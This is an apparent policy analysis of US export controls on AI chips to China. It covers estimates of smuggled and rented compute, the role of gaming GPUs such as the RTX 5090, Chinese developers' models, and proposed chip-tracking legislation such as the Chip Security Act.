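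The line for Chinese chips, by contrast, probably makes them look better than they are. Huawei's Ascend processors make up about 700,000 of the 904,000, and ChinaTalk doubts that they perform as well as their specifications suggest. Many are also only partly Chinese. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's best processor of 2025 found silicon from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Some of what looks like domestic production therefore depends on leaked components.

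A day later, ChinaTalk published another estimate, by a colleague who worked backwards from what China uses AI for. The colleague estimated that running models for Chinese companies' users, along with tasks such as surveillance and recommending videos, keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy at any moment. Allowing for quiet hours and spare capacity raises that to 431,000, and training needs about 128,000 more. The total of about 560,000 is the minimum China could manage with. The colleague assumed that 20% of all China's chips are working at a given moment, which puts the country's total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s.

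The match between the two totals is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20% is only the middle of a plausible range. That range runs from 10% to 30%, which would give a total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

China could have a shortage of chips even if most of the ones it has are idle at any moment. According to ChinaTalk, training needs the best chips, such as H800s and smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. China may have plenty of compute for running models and still be short of what it needs to train new ones. Chips can also belong to owners with too little use for them, such as the half-empty data centres that tried to sell their RTX 4090 Ds.

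China has a small share of the world's compute on any of these estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025. Their share had fallen over time and was smaller than that of each of the largest American cloud companies. This estimate excludes smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's total, which includes both, is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

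### How much was smuggled

The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI in April 2026, puts smuggled chips at about a third of China's total. Smugglers must divert each chip from legal trade and then sell it in China, so Epoch AI could estimate the quantity of smuggled chips from either the diversions or the sales.

At the export end, it listed cases from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. Together they come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that:

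- Prosecutors accuse people at Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch counts as about 141,000 H100-equivalents.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch counts the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

Most of these allegations remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch reduced the figures. It then raised them to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling is detected. The result was 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

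To estimate the total from sales in China, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch assumed that a seller handled between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher limit for the months in 2025 when Chinese companies could not buy H20s. This gave an estimate of 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

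Epoch then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the export side. The combined figure of 660,000 is still closer to the higher estimate, because both distributions have a long tail of very large values that pulls the average up. Averaging also narrowed the 90% range to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. That range may make the result look more certain than it is, because several cases appear on both lists and both lists depend on what the same prosecutors and reporters found.

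Smuggled chips made up between a little under a fifth and more than half of the compute in China, based on Epoch's range of estimates.

Earlier estimates were lower than Epoch's but overlap with it. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk counted each of those as one H100 and added its own estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, for the total of 452,000 in the ledger. Epoch assumed that smugglers had moved more of the newest chips, including roughly as many Blackwells as older ones in 2025.

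These three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of the CNAS method. A single case can also change them substantially. For example, ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 was 240,000 until the Supermicro case became public.

Every chip model named in Epoch's list of cases is a data-centre GPU. Even the smallest case, a college student with six chips, involved A100s. Smugglers of gaming cards may have attracted less attention from the reporters and prosecutors Epoch relied on. But because the list names no gaming cards, they can be tallied separately with little risk of counting them twice.

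### Where gaming cards fit

Nobody knows how many RTX 5090s have reached Chinese AI developers, so the table covers several possible numbers, counting each card as 0.42 of an H100. The last column converts the extra compute into time, using the same fivefold annual growth as before.

| RTX 5090s in Chinese AI servers | H100-equivalents | Added to a total of two million | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
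| 10,000 | 4,200 | 0.2% | half a day |
| 100,000 | 42,000 | 2% | 5 days |
| 300,000 | 127,000 | 6% | 2 weeks |
| 1 million | 423,000 | 21% | 6 weeks |

By the same method, smuggled data-centre GPUs gained Chinese developers about three months, and rented ones about another three.

The Chinese factory that took apart 4,000 cards in December 2023 would need about two years at that rate to process 100,000. Several factories could do it faster, so 100,000 is possible, but a million would require an industry, and there is little evidence of one.

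These figures favor gaming cards. For 16-bit training they would be about half as large, and accounting for the slow links between cards would lower them further.

Measuring chips in H100-equivalents can be misleading. By that measure, one RTX 5090 is worth almost three H20s, but few large companies would accept one of these gaming cards in place of three H20s. Chinese companies bought 1.5 million H20s when they could, because the H20 has three times the memory of the RTX 5090 and fast links to other chips.

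The cards look more important when compared only with the chips that China uses for training, which ChinaTalk estimates at 128,000 H100-equivalents. If developers used 100,000 RTX 5090s only for 16-bit training, the cards would add about 21,000 H100-equivalents, or a sixth. This assumes that the cards work together about as well as data-centre GPUs and belong to the companies that train large models.

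The uncertainty about data-centre GPUs is far greater than anything gaming cards could add. The top and bottom of Epoch's range for smuggling differ by the equivalent of about three million RTX 5090s.

### What Chinese developers say about chips

In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of the team's resources, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research on future models. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at no more than 20%. Other Chinese technology leaders were also cautious about their prospects that month, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

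Developers everywhere say they need more chips, and a company that is behind has a reason to blame American policy. But Chinese companies also have reasons to hide a shortage, such as impressing investors or showing that the controls have failed. ChinaTalk suspects that they underreport the compute they use to look more efficient. Lin's statement is useful because it describes how a shortage slows development, with the company giving up experiments to keep its service running.

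DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model, according to SemiAnalysis. The Chinese authorities had reportedly encouraged the company to use them, so Beijing's policy was partly responsible for the delay. But DeepSeek would have had less need to try Huawei's chips if it had had unrestricted access to Nvidia's.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Satellites can photograph data centres, which makes them easier to check than statements. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how much heat the cooling units on the site's roofs could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could draw. It infers which processors each building probably held from Huawei's chip sales at the time the building opened.

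Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese site has about 113,000 Ascend processors in use, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. The gap will not close soon, since *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Horinger is large by the standards of the trade in gaming cards. It would take about 190,000 RTX 5090s to match it on paper.

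A comparison of single sites is weak evidence of national totals, because Chinese companies may spread their chips across more sites. Horinger had used only about 11% of the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold. But training one very large model requires many chips in one place, or at least linked by very fast connections, so the size of the largest sites still matters.

A harder objection is that China might have had smaller data centres anyway, because its companies spend much less on them. That surely explains some of the gap. Lack of power does not seem to be the problem, as China has plenty. There was also no lack of demand for American chips, since Chinese companies asked to buy more than 3.4 million in the six months after President Trump allowed H200 sales.

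Those requests roughly indicate how much the controls held back. If every chip were as fast as an H100, filling them would have raised China's total from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 6.2 million, a difference of about six months. The controls could have held back less than this, because companies that expect officials to cut their orders tend to ask for more than they need, and many would have stopped renting chips abroad once they could buy them.

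### Moonshot's next model

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, has released a major version of its Kimi model about every six months. K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026) reports that K4 might then not appear until the middle of 2027, and that compute inside China could not make up for the loss.

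This evidence is unusually direct because it compares the same company with and without a source of American chips. But it is a forecast by unnamed people of what would happen if Moonshot lost all access to those chips abroad. So far, the company has reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, rented more compute in Europe and planned talks about training on Chinese chips.

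Z.ai, another Chinese developer, missed its November 2026 target for releasing its GLM-5.5 model, but chip controls explain at most part of the delay, and possibly none of it so far. One source blamed the delay partly on OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The same source said the November rule on rented compute could push the release into 2027.

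### Efficiency and "Whack-a-Chip"

Sceptics of the controls argue that better software can make up for worse chips. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta and colleagues test this on Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese internet company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said in its documentation that it had trained the model on H20s, which were still unrestricted. Hunyuan-Large matched or outperformed leading open models of the time, including Meta's Llama 3.1.

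According to the paper, Tencent did this by dividing Hunyuan-Large into experts, as DeepSeek did with R1, to reduce the calculation for each token. Tencent also used 16-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic and split the model among many GPUs. Gupta and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware are a poor way to restrain a country whose developers can keep improving their software.

The paper overstates the H20's performance, putting it at three-quarters of the H100's when its arithmetic speed is closer to 15%. The lower figure makes Tencent's achievement more impressive. But Tencent could buy H20s in large numbers, so its success shows that the 2024 rules left a great deal of useful compute on sale. It doesn't show that Tencent would have done as well with only what the 2025 rules allowed. The paper also documents that Tencent used restricted A100s for one other model and that researchers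 on a project linked to the company used H100s, so Chinese developers evidently still found those chips worth having.

Efficiency gains help all developers, including those with more chips. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a given model, a company with ten times its rival's compute still has ten times as much once both use the method, and it can now train a larger model.

The case for efficiency is stronger if a shortage of chips led Chinese developers to methods they would otherwise have found later. SemiAnalysis describes such adaptations, including processing many users' requests together and dividing the work of answering them between groups of chips. Z.ai says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. Any such gains reduce how much the controls have slowed China, but American companies can copy the methods that Chinese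 developers publish.

### Kimi K3 and rented chips

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is probably the best single piece of evidence that the controls have failed. A few days earlier, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, then released a model that early assessments rated on par with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, though behind the best American models (The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). The American and British governments jointly assessed it as about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

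A six-month lag makes it unlikely that the controls have set Chinese developers back by years. But Moonshot seems to have had access to good chips. The White House said that Moonshot had trained K3 on restricted American chips in Thailand. White House technology director Michael Kratsios said that the company had also acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell data-centre GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. It was illegal to buy those chips but legal to rent them abroad. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites reporting by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive for K3.

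American officials also accused Moonshot of distilling American models, while Moonshot attributed K3's performance to its own design changes. If the officials are right, Moonshot could not have built as good a model with its compute alone.

K3 therefore shows how large the gap in the controls was for rented chips, and it is weak evidence that Chinese developers can do without American ones. Other Chinese companies besides Moonshot have used this gap. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in South East Asia, and in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s through a Japanese cloud company, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Each B200 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so that one contract provided as much compute on paper as 89,000 RTX 5090s.

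Long-distance delays don't seem to stop Chinese companies from using rented chips abroad for large training runs, given what Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot have done. Only the links between the chips have to be fast, so the developer can send instructions from another country. ChinaTalk had thought the delays would probably prevent such runs.

The amount of compute China rents is the least certain figure in this tally. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to about nine million H100-equivalents. The upper end would be more than four times all the compute inside China. If the true figure were close to that, Chinese companies would hardly have been short of chips before November 2026, and the case that export controls slow China's AI development would rest mostly on what happens now.

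The effects of the November rule will show how much these chips mattered. Nvidia has already responded by asking manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report that 陳 cites. If Chinese companies lost all the rented compute in ChinaTalk's ledger, their total compute would fall by 36%. The full effect will not be visible until 2027 at the earliest, after the 90-day period for existing operators ends.

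### The effect on Chinese chipmakers

The controls may also speed up the growth of China's chip industry. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or a smaller Chinese chipmaker, which can spend the money on developing better chips. If that makes China self-sufficient sooner, the controls could slow its AI development now but help it later.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, nearly as much as Chinese companies had supplied in total through the end of 2025. But Nvidia will ship the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026. Somala and Bye (2026), summarizing the same research in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the gap at roughly 25 times.

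Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller company, has reported that its Tiangai 300 beats the H200 on some measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). But by mid-2025 the company had shipped chips equivalent to only about 9,600 H100s in total.

Huawei's problem is supply, which more customers alone cannot solve. High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck in 2026, and about a third of the processors Huawei produces that year will use memory it stockpiled or smuggled from abroad. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The United States also restricts sales of the machines that make advanced chips, so Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. These controls, which are separate from those on finished GPUs, limit how much Huawei can gain from the extra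 demand.

Selling China more American chips might not weaken its chip industry either. The Chinese government has restricted imports of the H20 and H200, which guarantees Huawei customers whatever Washington decides. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that H200 sales ease Chinese developers' chip shortage in the short term but do not appear to be changing China's drive to make its own chips. That drive began well before the controls, with the industrial plan China announced in 2015.

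H200 sales could help China a lot in the short term. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Actual sales have been far lower. The spur to Chinese chipmakers could matter more in the next decade, when Huawei plans to get around its manufacturing limits by stacking layers of circuits. Its first AI processor made this way is due in 2030.

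### Who gets the leaked gaming cards

If a leading developer were using gaming cards on a large scale, there would probably be some sign of it. Tencent's code instead suggests that it didn't use them for Hunyuan-Large, because the code turns on direct exchanges between servers, which Nvidia blocks on gaming cards. Gupta and colleagues used this setting to rule out gaming cards even without the company's own statement. The same setting would be weaker evidence today, because the Puro-2B group has got around that block on RTX 5090s.

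The other large Chinese models with known hardware were also trained on data-centre GPUs, including DeepSeek's V3 on H800s and, reportedly, Kimi K3 on Blackwell chips. Large clusters elsewhere also use data-centre GPUs. At the end of 2025, 18 of the 20 largest documented ones mainly used chips of the H100's generation, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). A company might keep quiet about using restricted gaming cards, but it would have at least as much reason to hide restricted data-centre GPUs, and there is plenty of evidence of those.

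Gaming cards spread among small laboratories and universities matter less in the race to build the most capable models than the same amount of compute would at Moonshot. A hundred groups with 100 cards each cannot combine them to train one large model.

Small users can still help the leading developers indirectly. A startup that runs its chatbot on RTX 4090s does not need to rent H800s, which leaves more of them for Alibaba or DeepSeek. The ledger already allows for this because it counts every card as equal in usefulness to a data-centre GPU of the same speed. The 2% for 100,000 cards is therefore a high estimate of the effect. University students who learn to train models on gaming cards may also go on to work for the leading companies, and the methods their research groups publish are free for anyone to use.

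Many military uses, however, do not need a leading model. A program that recognises ships in drone footage can be small enough to train on a few gaming cards. Ten cards at a university with links to the defence industry would add almost nothing to China's total computing power, but they could still defeat one of BIS's main purposes.

The rule on rented chips could lead small companies, more than large developers, to turn to gaming cards. Replacing all the rented compute in ChinaTalk's ledger would take about 2.4 million RTX 5090s, more than anyone could supply. A large developer will look first for other data-centre GPUs, as Moonshot has in Europe. A small company that loses a few dozen rented H100s could replace much of their speed with about a hundred gaming cards bought on the open market in China.

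## Can rules separate gamers from AI developers?

Rules can separate gamers from large AI developers fairly well, but not from small ones. Nobody needs thousands of graphics cards to play games, so a huge order stands out. But an order for ten cards from a small laboratory looks much like orders from ten gamers.

| Option | What it would stop | Cost to ordinary buyers | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
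| Keep the present limits | Legal bulk sales of the fastest cards to China | Weaker cards in China, sometimes higher prices elsewhere | Smuggling, and cards designed to fall just under a limit |
| Make sellers check buyers | Large orders from suspicious companies | Forms and ID checks | Small orders and private resale |
| Track chips after sale | Unnoticed resale of data-centre GPUs | Little, if gaming cards are exempt | Chips that are offline or tampered with |
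| Build limits into the card | Some AI uses of legally sold cards | Slower AI at home | Someone removes the limit |
| Stop controlling gaming cards | Nothing | More competition from Chinese buyers | AI chips sold as gaming cards |

### What IAPS recommended

IAPS advised BIS to keep treating data-centre GPUs differently from other chips for now, but eventually to replace the marketing test with a technical definition that chip designers could not get around. It knew of no such definition. BIS has kept the distinction. The memory bandwidth limit the government added in April 2025 is a step towards a technical test, because it applies regardless of how Nvidia markets a chip.

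The same limit nearly put another recommendation into effect, that BIS refuse licence exceptions for gaming cards well suited to large AI workloads. It ended sales in China of the RTX 5090 D, which had the same memory as the RTX 5090.

IAPS also wanted BIS to deny exceptions to companies on its blacklist and to those with close ties to them through ownership or partnerships. Blacklisted companies already cannot use the exceptions for gaming cards, so the remaining question is how far to extend the blacklist. In September 2025 BIS extended it to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but suspended that rule in November, initially for a year, as part of a trade truce with China. An ownership rule would also miss organisations linked only by partnership, such as Shanghai Maritime University, which supplies the defence industry but is not part of it.

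The United States has only partly adopted IAPS's recommendation on exporter checks. IAPS wanted BIS to require the checks as a condition of using a licence exception, but the federal guidance behind forms like Micro Center's only recommends such checks.

Checks work best on distributors. A workshop that converts 4,000 gaming cards a month for AI use would most easily buy them by the pallet, and a distributor can ask why a company with no shops wants so many. If distributors refused to sell to it, the workshop would need to make about 130 single-card purchases a day, which is possible with enough helpers but slower and more expensive. Checks on individual buyers inconvenience far more gamers and do not cover second-hand sales.

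IAPS also asked BIS to monitor where gaming cards go and whether AI developers use them. BIS has not published figures on either. Congress gave the agency more money, but later than IAPS wanted. BIS had requested $223 million for 2025, up from $191 million, but its budget stayed flat that year and rose to about $235 million in 2026.

Manufacturers were advised to void the warranties of gaming cards used in data centres in countries of concern, refuse to support those cards, and avoid distributors likely to supply such data centres. Losing a warranty would hardly deter a workshop that takes the card apart on arrival, or a buyer whose local repair shop can fix it.

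Finally, IAPS wanted manufacturers to make gaming cards more distinct from data-centre GPUs. Manufacturers already have a commercial reason, since a company that can't use gaming cards for AI has to buy something more expensive. But IAPS warned that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only way to earn money from Chinese AI developers. Nvidia would then profit from making the cards as good at AI as the rules allowed.

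### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification means checking where a chip is after it is sold. An inspector can visit the data centre and count the chips, or a computer can check over the internet by timing how long the chip takes to reply.

In the second method, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so that another computer can't answer for it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and this one has to go there and back:

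Greatest possible distance = reply time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

A chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was still in or near the city. A reply through fibre from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed up the signal, so a chip can't seem nearer than it is.

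The method gives good evidence when a chip passes. A failure is harder to interpret, because a slow network or a server switched off for repairs can look the same as a smuggled chip. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also answer from another location.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require checks of this kind on exported AI chips. As introduced in May 2025, the bill gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Supermicro, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

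As of 9 December 2026, the bill was not yet law. It was one of three chip bills in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed the chip measures the week before (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a different chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill.

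The most detailed recent wording is from June, when Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding the measure to the defence bill. Bill Huizenga is a Republican representative from Michigan. The text gives Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, and lets it choose among several kinds:

- regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
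- regular statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it still has all the chips
- timed replies to a landmark server
- any other method that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce could vary the requirement by region and buyer, and could waive it if the rule put American chip companies at an undue disadvantage. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require the equivalent of ten more BIS employees and cost $12 million through 2031. The $12 million is less than 1% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

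### Does the bill cover gaming cards?

The June text excludes gaming cards. The BIS classification numbers it uses, including 3A090 and 4A090, would cover the RTX 5090 on their own, but the text leaves out chips and products that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". Unlike BIS's exemption for gaming chips, this exclusion has no speed cap. An exporter would still need a licence or a NAC notice to send an RTX 5090 to China, but Nvidia would not have to track the card.

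Earlier versions were broader. The U.S. Senate bill, as introduced, defined covered chips by classification number. The House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would have allowed the Secretary to narrow coverage to chips marketed for AI data centres. The exclusion protects gamers only if the December bill keeps it.

The wording matters even more for the AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills. A former official said the defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Every RTX 50 card uses a Blackwell chip, including the cheap RTX 5060, so a ban on the whole generation would affect millions of gamers in China who have no trouble buying cards now. But *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), proposed in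 June, excludes chips not meant for data centres from its licence requirement, as does the Senate Banking Committee's text of the GAIN AI Act.

Professional cards are harder to classify. Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 6000 in a server edition and a workstation edition, with the same chip and the same 96 GB of memory. The exclusion in the June text clearly does not apply to the server edition, but a lawyer could argue that it applies to the workstation edition. Smugglers would then have a good reason to choose the workstation edition.

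Tracking data-centre GPUs could also push some buyers towards gaming cards. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025. If tracking had stopped half of them, and the buyers had replaced a tenth of the lost computing power with RTX 5090s, they would have needed about 78,000 cards. China would still have had much less computing power, but gamers would have had fewer cards to buy.

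### The case for tracking, and the objections

BIS has little ability to track a chip after its first sale. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, argues that tracking would make the existing controls more effective because China has repeatedly obtained smuggled chips for its AI companies. Regular checks would be especially useful in cases like Megaspeed's, where Nvidia could account for only part of what the company had imported. An alert within weeks would let investigators act before the chips passed through several more traders.

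Chip tracking seems feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia had already developed optional software that can show data-centre owners where their GPUs are.

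Security specialists object that attackers could exploit the mechanism. The same chips go into American government and military computers, so attackers who found a flaw in it might locate those computers or even disable them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. That criticism concerns the original Senate bill, which would have required the government to study ways of changing how diverted chips work.

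The June text partly addresses this concern. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geographical lock or any physical change to the chip, and its requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States. But Nvidia might find it simpler to put the same software on every chip, and a flaw in that software would then affect American owners too.

The exemption for chips in the United States also helps smugglers. If Nvidia added the mechanism only to chips that buyers declared for export, servers like those that EarthMade allegedly smuggled would leave the country without it.

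Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that it calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so a data centre could borrow or move chips before inspectors arrived. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill passes. Both points follow from the bill's text, though Commerce could choose surprise inspections and move faster.

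Extending the checks to gaming cards would make these problems worse. Data centres keep their GPUs online and in one place, but a gamer may move house, sell the card or play offline for months, so BIS would get many false alarms. Its record of each card's location and user would also show where gamers live. Workshops that already rebuild cards would have a strong incentive to disable the checks.

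### The 2021 limit on mining

Manufacturers can also build a restriction into the card itself. Nvidia tried this in 2021, when gamers were competing for cards with people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earned coins by running repetitive calculations on the cards, so they would pay far more than the list price for a card that could earn back its cost.

In February 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, without slowing games. It added the limiter to most of its other new gaming cards that spring. It also launched a separate line of mining cards, which had no display outputs, so miners could not later sell them to gamers. That line brought in $550 million in the year to January 2022, so Nvidia had a commercial interest in keeping miners and gamers apart.

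The limiter did not hold. Miners recovered part of the lost speed within months, and by May 2022 they had defeated it completely.

The mining limiter on the RTX 3060 brought gamers little visible benefit, and the end of demand from miners later helped them more. The card had a list price of $329 but sold for more than twice that in the months after its launch. Prices might have risen further without the limiter, but a worldwide chip shortage and strong demand from people stuck at home during the pandemic also affected them. Prices fell during 2022 as cryptocurrencies lost value, and that September Ethereum stopped using mining.

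### Limits on AI

An AI limiter would be harder to design than the Ethereum mining limiter. Mining was one calculation with a recognisable pattern, while AI developers use many kinds of model and keep changing their methods. Games also run AI models, such as Nvidia's DLSS, which uses the tensor cores to turn a low-resolution image into a sharper one. A limiter that misclassified DLSS as AI development would slow down games.

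The RTX 5090 D doesn't have to detect what it is being used for, because Nvidia slowed all of its AI arithmetic. But if someone removed this limit, the card's AI speed would rise by about 41%, to that of a full RTX 5090.

Breaking a lock is also more serious for export controls than it was for mining. The mining boom was already ending when miners beat the limiter. If a Chinese laboratory had 10,000 locked cards, breaking the lock would speed up all of them at once, and the United States could not take the cards back.

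Physical limits are usually more durable. There are no reports of Chinese workshops restoring the cores that Nvidia disabled in the RTX 4090 D. Leaving out NVLink is another physical limit, and it barely affects gamers because hardly any recent games use more than one graphics card. But it only hinders training large models, not running small ones.

Memory is a less reliable limit because workshops can add more. Nvidia could try to design GPUs that work only with their original amount of memory. Gamers would hardly notice, since very few upgrade a card's memory. The small companies and hobbyists who buy 48 GB conversions would lose a cheap option, and workshops would look for a way around the restriction.

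### Leaving gaming cards out of the controls

The best argument for exempting gaming cards is that they supply so little of China's compute. Even 100,000 RTX 5090s would add only about 2% to it. The servers in the Supermicro case alone had as much compute as about 330,000 of the cards. BIS has limited staff, so the time it spends on shipments of gaming cards leaves less for servers. An exemption would also spare shops and small firms outside China the trouble of licences.

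However, the 2% figure describes a market where the controls already apply. If Chinese companies could order the cards directly from distributors, they might buy many more. Half a million RTX 5090s would add about 10% to the compute inside China, worth about three weeks. That many cards could also equal several months of Nvidia's sales to the rest of the world, so an exemption might raise prices for gamers elsewhere, at least until Nvidia increased production.

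A stronger objection is that, with no speed cap, Nvidia could sell future AI chips in China as gaming cards. IAPS's warning about incentives applies here, because the company would gain an enormous market. The Chip Security Act can do without a cap because BIS's limits would still apply to the cards the act leaves out. If those limits were also removed, only the marketing test would remain.

An exemption might not help gamers in China either. Chinese customs already blocks the RTX 5090 D V2, apparently because AI developers were using it. Beijing would have even more reason to block the full RTX 5090, which is better at AI.

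A narrower exemption could replace the speed cap with limits on features that AI developers need more than gamers do. For example, BIS could exempt any card with no dedicated link to other GPUs and at most 32 GB of memory. The RTX 5090 would qualify, while the H100 and the RTX PRO 6000 would not. Gamers in China could buy faster cards as Nvidia released them, though BIS would have to raise the memory limit as games needed more. Small AI developers could also buy these cards, and workshops would try to add memory to them.
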